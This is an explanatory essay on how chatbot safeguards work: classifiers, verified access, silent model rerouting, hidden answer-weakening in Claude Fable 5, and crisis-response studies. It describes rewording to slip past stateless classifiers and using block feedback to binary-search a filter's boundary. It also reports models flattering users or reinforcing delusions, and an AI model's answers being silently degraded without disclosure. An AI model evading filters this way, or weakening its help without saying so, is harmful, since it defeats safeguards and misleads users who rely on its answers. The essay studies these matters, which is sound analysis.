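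|---|---|---|
| "What is a lethal dose of digoxin?" | 0.85 | Blocked |
| "How much digoxin is too much for an adult?" | 0.72 | Blocked |
| "I'm a nurse. How much digoxin is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys?" | 0.64 | Blocked |
| "A patient may have taken digoxin twice. What signs should I watch for, and who should I call?" | 0.20 | Allowed |

This kind of question is hard even for the updated Fable 5 classifier because Anthropic wants to allow more clinical tasks but still treats toxicology as dual-use.

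A *stateless classifier*, which keeps no record of earlier messages, scores each version of the nurse's question separately. The failed attempts don't count against the nurse, and the last message gets through. An attacker who keeps rewording a request benefits in the same way. If the classifier instead reads the whole conversation, the word "lethal" in the opening question might be enough to block the last message. The nurse would then do better to edit the opening question.

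An account-level check would register three flags within a few minutes. Three might not be a high volume, but a nurse on a poisons ward could collect many more in a week. Even requests about the staff rota could then take longer.

The count is misleading if the system treats the flags as independent evidence. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Three unrelated harmless messages would all be flagged only once in a billion times:

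0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

But the nurse's messages are versions of the same question. If a wrong flag on one version makes a wrong flag on the next 80 percent likely, the calculation becomes:

0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00064

That is about one in 1,600. Three flags on one reworded question are therefore much weaker evidence of bad intent than three flags on unrelated questions. A system could count close variants as one event, but it would then need another way to detect someone who tries 50 variants of a harmful request.

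A longer account history could also help the nurse, because a year of ordinary questions about patient care might make a single alarming one less suspicious. Anthropic says it is working on "a range of account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks, but doesn't specify them.

The model itself could make the best use of the context, if the app passes it the whole exchange. It could detect that the questions had moved from a dose to warning signs and whom to call, information that would be of little use to a poisoner. It could also have responded to the opening question by asking whether someone had taken the drug and recommending a poisons helpline. But it can't verify that the user is a nurse, and it might even treat the claim as a cover story because it appears only after two failed attempts.

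If the app leaves out the blocked messages, the model receives only the last one, which doesn't look suspicious on its own. The classifier would then have deprived the model of its main advantage, the context of the conversation, but in this case the nurse would still get a helpful answer.

A safeguard can sometimes tell a user repairing a legitimate request from one evading the safeguard by comparing what each answer would reveal. Someone disguising a harmful request usually wants the same information under milder wording, but the nurse's last message asks for different information. The middle two messages would still look suspicious under this test because they ask for roughly the same dose as the opening question.

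### Verified access

Companies can also check who the user is through *verified-access programmes*, in which people or organisations apply for looser safeguards and the company decides whether their work qualifies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people acting in good faith.

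Anthropic has a programme for each of its two main dual-use fields, cybersecurity and biology. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security teams, with fewer blocks than the ordinary models. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models with more permissive biology safeguards. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic planned to begin with a small number of biology researchers.

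Verifying users is a sensible remedy for specialists whose everyday work looks dangerous. It gives the company information that no classifier can find in the message, and harmful requests are presumably rarer among vetted users. Specialists also don't have to disguise legitimate work in vague language, which could look evasive and make the answers less useful.

But vetting an organisation doesn't establish the purpose of every request from it. An employee can misuse an approved account, or someone can steal one. An approved organisation may also pass on other people's requests. In the case Tom's Guide reported, some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to military institutions. OpenAI limits this risk in its cybersecurity programme by restricting access in company-managed workspaces to approved internal users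 and workflows, and companies can't extend that access to their customers.

The conditions exclude many people with legitimate questions. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations and covers internal research and development, so a nurse treating a patient might not qualify. OpenAI's biology route is open to eligible researchers at approved organisations. Students, independent researchers and novelists may have no suitable organisation to apply through, and a small clinic may not have time to apply.

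Data retention rules could deter others, such as a hospital with strict rules on patient records. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models. In November 2026, it was still preparing an alternative that would store conversations on the customer's own systems.

For most people who ask about symptoms or medicines, a more precise classifier is a better remedy than verification. The August update covered everyone who used Fable 5, including people who would never have thought they needed special access, and nobody had to apply for it. Verification can't help a nurse who needs an answer tonight unless the hospital has already been accepted. It matters more for virologists and drug designers, whose requests Anthropic still intends to block on its general models.

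## Should users be told which layer stepped in?

People can only work around a safeguard if they know it was triggered. The nurse in the digoxin example reworded the question because the app had visibly blocked it. If the app had sent the question to a weaker model without saying so, the nurse might have relied on that model's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed answers for safety reasons without telling users, and users of both objected strongly.

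### ChatGPT's safety router

In early September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, users found that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system decided whether to switch separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

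Paying subscribers had two main complaints. They couldn't turn off the router, which could override the model they had selected, and they couldn't easily see when it had done so. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that one subscriber complained of "silent overrides". A notice would have dealt only with the second complaint.

Users also thought the router reacted to harmless messages. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges, including two requests for the same summary. The selected model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but a model called gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the user's name for the chatbot. The switch looks unnecessary, but one pair isn't enough to tell whether the praise, the name or something earlier in the conversation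 caused it. Lex, who writes under a pseudonym, asked OpenAI to publish the kinds of message that trigger the router.

Naming the model only on request is a weak form of disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The answer may also mislead them. The router picks a model for each message, so the question "Which model are you?" may go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply that made them suspicious.

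A label on each reply avoids this problem, and ChatGPT had something similar. The technology news site The Decoder reported that hovering over the "Regenerate" button showed which model had written an answer. In an undated forum post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes a message that GPT-5 had been used, while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

Labels did not end the complaints. When OpenAI held a question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users complained that they had selected an older model but received replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". The Decoder cautions that these users were unusually engaged, and that most ChatGPT users never explore the available models. The complaints show that some users care a great deal about which model answers, but they don't show how common this concern is.

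In October 2025, OpenAI began sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant and repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to that policy up to August 2026.

### How Codex users discovered a switch

OpenAI also rerouted suspected cyber misuse in Codex before it notified users. On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that the tool had slowed and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. The discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), also includes a report that the switch happened again after the user verified their identity with OpenAI.

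A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be a company statement promising notifications throughout Codex "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April the rerouting appeared in both a notice and the logs.

OpenAI lists older versions of the notices that told users their conversations had "multiple flags" for a possible cybersecurity or biological safety risk. The June 2026 version instead said that "this request" required additional safety checks.

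The newer wording sounds less accusing, but it doesn't name a category and can point to the wrong cause. Recent activity on the account could trigger the same checks, even if the current request was about a spreadsheet. Rewriting that request wouldn't address the cause.

### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, described safeguards against using the model to develop frontier AI. They covered requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give a less effective answer to these requests instead of refusing them or passing them to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

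Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It gives three examples of how the safeguards could weaken an answer:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model reads.
- *Steering vectors* shift the model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

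These safeguards are hard to classify as either a fallback or a refusal. Something other than the model's own decision triggered the change, as with an interface-level fallback. But an altered form of the main model still wrote the reply, which contained no refusal for the user to recognise.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those organisations could have a much larger share of their own requests affected. If they sent 1 percent of Anthropic's traffic and all the affected requests came from them, 3 percent of their requests would get weakened answers, and the share would rise to 30 percent if they sent only 0.1 percent of the traffic.

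The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic as well as from the company's critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage".

Many critics also objected to the restriction itself, but some treated the secrecy as a separate issue. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible biology and cyber filters, however frustrating they were. He asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but called hiding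 the restriction a serious mistake.

The hidden safeguards also conflicted with Anthropic's guidance for Claude's own behaviour, because they made its answers worse without telling users. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude may keep its reasons for declining private, but it should be open about not helping.

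Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, which takes time. It said invisible ones could target requests more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

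Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, describes the replacement, which treats flagged requests like those about biology and cybersecurity. The apps now switch to an Opus model and tell the user, and the API gives a category for the block. The restriction itself remains. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic defended it on national security grounds, including the risk that adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

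### Four things a company can disclose

These disputes involve four different pieces of information:

- That a safeguard acted. The user learns that the system blocked, delayed, rerouted or weakened an answer.
- Which model answered. The user learns, for example, that Opus 4.8 wrote the reply instead of Fable 5.
- Which category was triggered, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- The exact rule. This could include the text that set off the classifier, its score, the threshold or the detailed policy.

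A company can disclose each of these in general documentation or at the moment it affects someone. Anthropic's original system card told the public that Fable 5 might weaken some answers, but users couldn't tell which ones. The table shows what users could learn at the time:

| Safeguard | That it acted | Which model answered | Which category | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety router, 2025 | No consistent notice | When asked, and sometimes on a label | No | No |
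| Codex cyber rerouting, February 2026 | No | In detailed logs | No | No |
| OpenAI's additional checks, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, since the user chose whether to switch | In older notices only | No |
| Fable 5's AI development safeguards at launch | No | Fable 5, without mention of the changes | No | No |
| The same safeguards after the reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the API | No |

General disclosure without individual notices can make users doubt ordinary mistakes. Suppose that a safeguard weakens 3 percent of an organisation's answers, that all of these are poor, and that 10 percent of the rest are poor for ordinary reasons. The share of poor answers that the safeguard caused is:

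0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 0.24

About one in four poor answers would be deliberate, and the user couldn't tell which. At the overall rate of 0.03 percent, only about one in 330 poor answers would be deliberate, but people who had read the system card might still suspect that any of the others were too.

### Why a silently weakened answer does more harm

A visible block costs the user the answer and the time it takes to find another source. A silently weakened answer can cost more, because the user may spend time looking for a mistake of their own or act on bad advice. We can compare the two with a simple formula:

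cost of a visible block = *A*

expected cost of a silently weakened answer = *d* × (*A* + *T*) + (1 − *d*) × *W*

Here *A* is the burden of getting the answer elsewhere, *d* is the chance that the user discovers the problem, *T* is the time they lose before then, and *W* is the harm from relying on the answer if they never discover the problem.

Take an engineer who asks how to divide a training job among hundreds of chips. Suppose another source would take one hour to find. The engineer has a 70 percent chance of discovering that the weakened plan is poor, after six hours of testing. Otherwise, the plan wastes 40 hours of work. The expected cost is:

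0.7 × (1 + 6) + 0.3 × 40 = 16.9 hours

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the task. If the answer were obviously useless, the engineer would discard it at once and lose little more than if the request had been blocked. If the request were for a team name, a mediocre answer might be better than none. The harm is greatest when an answer is important and hard to check.

The example also bears on Anthropic's argument that invisible safeguards could produce fewer false positives. With these figures, a visible safeguard could wrongly block almost 17 times as many requests as an invisible one before it wasted more of legitimate users' time in total. Openness may still have had a drawback, since Anthropic warned that users might experience more false positives as it refined the visible version.

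Outsiders would also have struggled to check that the hidden version made few mistakes. A biologist whose question about proteins triggers a visible fallback can report it, but an engineer who isn't told that an answer was weakened may blame the model, the prompt or their own code. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

A visible fallback can also give a weaker answer, but the user knows which model wrote it and can test that model separately. Nobody outside Anthropic could do this with the altered Fable 5. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but this doesn't show how good its answers were.

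Researchers who compare models need this information too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent with its safeguards on. In 20.9 percent of attempts, though, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the relevant safeguards, scored 88.0 percent, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7 percent. Without a record of the switches, researchers could mistake the effect of the safeguards for a limit on Fable 5's ability.

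### What users can do with the information

The case for disclosure is that it helps people repair the conversation, judge the answer and appeal. The case for withholding is that it can help attackers and interrupt legitimate users. These arguments carry different weight for each of the four disclosures. The ratings below are our own judgement, not measurements:

| What the user learns | Helps with repair | Helps to judge the answer | Helps with an appeal | Helps an attacker | Interrupts |
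|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard acted | Somewhat | A lot | A lot | Somewhat | Depends on the design |
| Which model answered | A little | A lot | Somewhat | A little | Hardly, as a label |
| Which category was triggered | A lot | A little | A lot | A little | A little |
| The exact rule | A lot | A little | A lot | A lot | More, if it needs a long explanation |

Knowing whether the wrapper or the model stepped in helps users decide what to try next. If the model declined, the user can explain the purpose in the next message. If a classifier in the wrapper blocked the request, an explanation may not help, because the blocked text remains in the conversation. The classifier may also have reacted to a file or a saved memory, in which case rewriting the message would not fix the problem.

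A notice that names the safety category can help users narrow down what triggered it. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and sees a biology notice can look for a column of toxin names rather than guess which part of the material caused the problem.

Users mainly need to know which model wrote an answer to judge it. A pharmacist might trust Fable 5 to compare two complex treatment plans but want to double-check the same comparison if an older model wrote it. Knowing the category helps less, because it describes the request rather than the quality of the answer.

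Users need the most detail when they appeal. OpenAI's support team asks for the exact safety message and the model, which a user can't supply if the system shows neither. Delays can also matter, because OpenAI can suspend an API customer's access to its cyber-capable models after repeated suspicious activity, and customers who need it back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support. OpenAI can suspend the whole organisation over one person's activity if the developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier.

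The wrapper has to show the notice itself or pass it to the model, because a model with no record of the block may invent a reason when the user asks what happened.

### What experiments suggest about explanations

Experiments on misunderstandings and refusals suggest that a notice helps more when it tells people what to do next. In Bohus and Rudnicky's study of RoomLine, a notice alone worked about as well as silence, while listing what callers could say worked clearly better.

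However, a bare notice could be more valuable for a silent switch between models than for a telephone system, because silence on the phone already suggests a problem and a silent switch gives users no such clue.

People may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study liked it when a chatbot marked the words it couldn't interpret. But the scripts decided in advance whether the repair worked, so the study can't show whether explanations helped people succeed.

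Ratings of openness can mislead too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, partial answers that didn't disclose what they left out scored slightly higher for transparency than refusals that gave a reason. A company that relied on ratings of satisfaction or openness could therefore conclude that hiding a limit works better than disclosing it.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In Bickmore and colleagues' study of medical questions, participants trusted Siri most, although it had the most potentially harmful outcomes. Disclosure should help people trust good answers and question bad ones, which may lower their trust overall.

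None of these experiments tested a notice about a switch between models. Researchers could test one directly by giving people the same rerouted answers, some with planted errors, and varying what the notice disclosed. One group would see no notice, another would see the model's name, and a third would also see the category. Researchers could then measure how many errors people caught, how many tasks they finished and how long they took. They would also need to give the notices to a team of attackers and measure whether the extra detail helped them.

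### What disclosure gives an attacker

An attacker learns from each visible block that a particular wording failed. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from blunt to mild, and the classifier blocks every version above a certain bluntness. The attacker could find the boundary in about ten attempts by trying the middle version and discarding half of the list each time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real classifiers don't sort messages so neatly, but the feedback would still save the attacker time.

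Saying nothing hides the intervention only if the system supplies a believable answer. An empty reply or a canned response shows that something stepped in. Users may also detect a switch to another model, as the Codex user did by noticing a change in speed. A determined attacker can look for such signs or compare answers from several accounts, while an ordinary user probably won't.

Silent weakening gives the most protection when an answer is hard to check. An attacker can test code in minutes, but discovering that a laboratory procedure doesn't work could take weeks. Withholding the notice could therefore delay someone making a weapon, but it would delay a legitimate scientist just as much if the classifier flagged their request by mistake. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags may be harmless.

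Anthropic's choices weaken the case for secrecy. It used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity from the start, even though feedback to an attacker could be very dangerous in those fields. It hid the safeguard only for AI development, and then decided that this was wrong.

Telling users which category the classifier flagged usually gives an attacker little new information. Someone asking how to make a pathogen more infectious already knows that the request concerns biology. The category is more informative to a user whose harmless spreadsheet triggered the classifier.

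Revealing the exact rule is different from naming the layer, especially if the rule includes a score, which gives much more guidance than a simple yes or no. In the digoxin example, falling scores would have shown the nurse that each change was helping, even while the system was still blocking the messages. An attacker could use the same scores to decide which changes to keep.

Companies can still explain their rules in general terms. They can publish examples of permitted and restricted requests without revealing the threshold or each message's score. For example, Lex asked for a list of the topics that trigger ChatGPT's router, which would not require OpenAI to publish the classifier.

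### When a notice gets in the way

How much a notice interrupts a conversation depends on its design. A small label beside the model's name, which users can open for more detail, avoids the distraction of a pop-up that they have to close before reading the reply. The difference may matter in a story or an emotional conversation, where even a brief safety message could feel intrusive.

Unsupervised software needs a different kind of notice, because nobody may be watching when an AI agent switches models halfway through a long programming task. Some Claude interfaces record an event whenever a fallback occurs, so a developer can find the affected work later. The application could also pause if the task requires a particular model, or mention the switch in its final report.

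A reasonable default is to show on every affected reply that a safeguard acted and which model answered. The notice should usually name the filter's category too, in wording that doesn't accuse the user, such as "Our biology filter sent this question to another model. It may have made a mistake." Companies have good reason to keep scores and thresholds private, but they could give vetted organisations more detail, such as the passage that triggered the filter. That would let a hospital find the line in a patient's file that keeps causing the switch, without giving the same help to everyone who tests the safeguards.

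## Which layer should respond when a user is in distress?

In an emotional conversation, a notice that the chat has switched to another model can feel intrusive, and so can a sudden message with a crisis line number. But a company needs a response ready for users who mention suicide, and neither the interface nor the model offers a safe one on its own.

Blocking a message from a user in distress can do harm even when the classifier is right, because someone who has just written that they want to die may take the block as rejection and stop talking. A user whose question about proteins is wrongly blocked loses some time. A fixed hotline message is dependable, since the wrapper can show the right number at any point in the conversation, but it can't respond to what the person wrote and it can end the conversation. A model can keep talking, ask what happened and find out whether the person is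 safe, but it can also miss the danger, agree with a hopeless thought or give information that makes things worse.

Anthropic uses both layers. It trains Claude to respond with care and point people towards human support, and its app also runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the classifier finds them, the app shows a banner with local helplines in addition to Claude's reply. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". It can also offer a tool for writing a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Users can dismiss the banner, which then won't appear again for about two hours.

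OpenAI, by contrast, put the referral in the model. In August 2025, it said it had trained ChatGPT to direct people with suicidal thoughts to 988, the American crisis line, or to Samaritans in the UK. Its classifiers were meant to block replies that went against the model's safety training.

### When training weakens in a long conversation

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that this arrangement worked better in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they underestimated its severity, so both layers could fail in the same conversation.

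OpenAI published the statement on 26 August and referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. That month, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a California court, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to their teenage son's suicide. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites the complaint for the further claim that OpenAI's testing for such behaviour was inadequate. These are allegations, and OpenAI's general admission about long conversations doesn't establish what caused any particular death.

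OpenAI didn't explain why the training weakens. One likely contributor is that a model rereads the whole conversation on every turn, including its own earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic tests for this by taking real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older models had handled, sometimes badly, and having a newer model continue them. It compares the results with simpler tests:

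| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Scenarios with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The figures are shares of appropriate responses. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages but differ by 30 percentage points in the longer scenarios. The tests use different material and criteria, so the drop from one row to the next doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The tests also leave out the app's system prompt and judge only the model's replies, so they show how the trained model responds without the app's safeguards.

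### OpenAI's figures and the retrained model

OpenAI made changes at both layers. It began routing sensitive conversations to other models, a change subscribers criticised for its secrecy, and it retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. The paper also estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

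The company also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in every million, contained signs of suicidal thinking. With the accuracy assumed in the earlier false-alarm example, a classifier would correctly flag 475 of these and mistakenly flag about 1,000 other messages. If each flag blocked a reply, the system would interrupt about two ordinary conversations for every one that needed attention. The same error rate is much easier to accept if each flag instead shows a banner that the user can close. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

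OpenAI reported several results for the retrained model's handling of suicide and self-harm, each with a different baseline:

| Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired replies in real traffic | GPT-5 as released in mid-August | About 65% fewer |
| Undesired replies in hard cases, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer |
| Automated test with over 1,000 hard conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% compliant, up from 77% |
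| Hard conversations that run long | None given | Over 95% reliable |

In the automated test, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of about 61 percent, which is close to the reduction estimated for real traffic. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

"Compliant" here means that a reply followed OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians whom the company asked to judge whether individual replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Part of the difficulty is therefore that experts disagree about what a good reply looks like, which training the model further can't resolve.

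### Notes that carry over between conversations

In a long conversation, the model can read earlier warning signs. But if someone describes a suicidal plan on Monday and opens a new chat on Wednesday with an ordinary-looking question, the second chat may contain no warning signs.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT can read these notes in a later conversation and refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or suggest support. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Like Anthropic's hidden reminders, safety summaries involve both the interface and the model.

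OpenAI tested the updates on simulated high-risk cases in which the danger became clear only over time:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk spread over several conversations | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |
| Risk spread over one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |

The first row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. The numbers show changes in how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI didn't publish the starting or final rates, or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

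No rate can exceed 100 percent, so we can still work out a limit on the earlier rate. If the 39 percent is a relative gain, the earlier rate was at most 72 percent, since 72 × 1.39 is about 100. If it is a gain in percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 61 percent. Before the update, ChatGPT therefore failed to give the intended response in at least 28 percent of the suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. The same reasoning gives at least 34 percent for harm to others. These were deliberately hard cases, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest the gap was large.

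The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note records a novelist's plot as a personal plan, later replies could be needlessly cautious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but it doesn't show how a mistaken note affects the user it describes.

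### What outside researchers found

Independent tests support some of OpenAI's account, though most of them examine the bare model and not the app. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had become colder than GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. The researchers ran each script five times on three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies, and scored them from 1 to 10:

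| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models detected danger more often, but they also more often gave advice that should come from a professional. In the script about panic attacks, the score for safe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

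Average scores can hide poor performance on individual turns. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot, and GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 on the first turn to 4 on the eighth. This decline resembles the weakening OpenAI described, but a simpler possible explanation is that the script contains no danger signs at first, so a model that is bad at noticing subtle ones would score well early and badly later.

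An automated judge gave all these scores using rubrics based on clinical research. Keeman and Keeman had no clinicians' ratings to compare them with, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool. They tested the models through OpenAI's API, with a short system prompt asking for warmth and honesty about limits, so the results don't reflect ChatGPT's own routing or interface.

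Kirgis and colleagues show that whether a user reaches a model through the API or the app can matter a great deal. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. Another model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or delusional ideas. The research assistants then graded every reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

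GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, and its bad behaviour there was about half as intense. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. An API test could therefore make ChatGPT look more or less dangerous than it was. OpenAI described the API versions as matching the ones in the app, so something else probably caused the differences, such as the system prompt or a filter. The audit can't identify the cause, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders have no way to test the router at scale.

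The timing of referrals also differed. In the app, GPT-4o suggested help most often on the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, which fits OpenAI's warning. GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often, peaking near the end. These results are better evidence than the API scores that the actual product improved, but they come from only 14 conversations per model. The two graders agreed only moderately, and the conversations were mainly about delusions, not suicide.

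The results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, according to an earlier benchmark that used the same prompts. By October, the ratio had reversed, though the model's name had not changed.

### When the user says no

Most tests stop once the chatbot has suggested a hotline. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) continued past that point, running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

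The first step worked almost perfectly. The chatbots recommended help in the first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations, and nearly always named a specific service. After that they diverged:

| Model | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
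| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved much like a fixed message. It almost always repeated the referral but rarely asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, then asked about safety in every reply. It often recommended help again once the subject changed.

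Models that were quicker to stop referring people to outside help were also more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support. Nepal and colleagues see this as a problem, because suicide prevention training for laypeople teaches them to connect a person with help rather than become the main support themselves. The training also teaches them to ask what is keeping the person from getting help, which only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help did.

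Chatbots kept recommending help through 1.26 more user refusals on average when the user stated an intention to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. Newer versions gave up sooner than older ones in all five pairs that the researchers compared, though the two Claude pairs started near zero. It isn't clear that giving up sooner is worse, since nobody has established how many times a chatbot should repeat the recommendation.

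These models were also tested through the API without a system prompt. In Claude's app, the banner could appear even if the model had stopped mentioning helplines. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested that app and found that Claude offers crisis resources and "holds firm even when users push back". The app's extra safeguards may explain the difference from the API results, but the testers may also have used different models and a different standard. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, arguing that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer.

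### What people do after a crisis message

A referral only helps if someone acts on it, and there is little direct evidence that people do. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep.

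Many did take some other useful step after the conversation. Twenty-two percent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to a friend or relative. Their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why they avoided helplines. About a third feared being judged, a third had nobody available at the time, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

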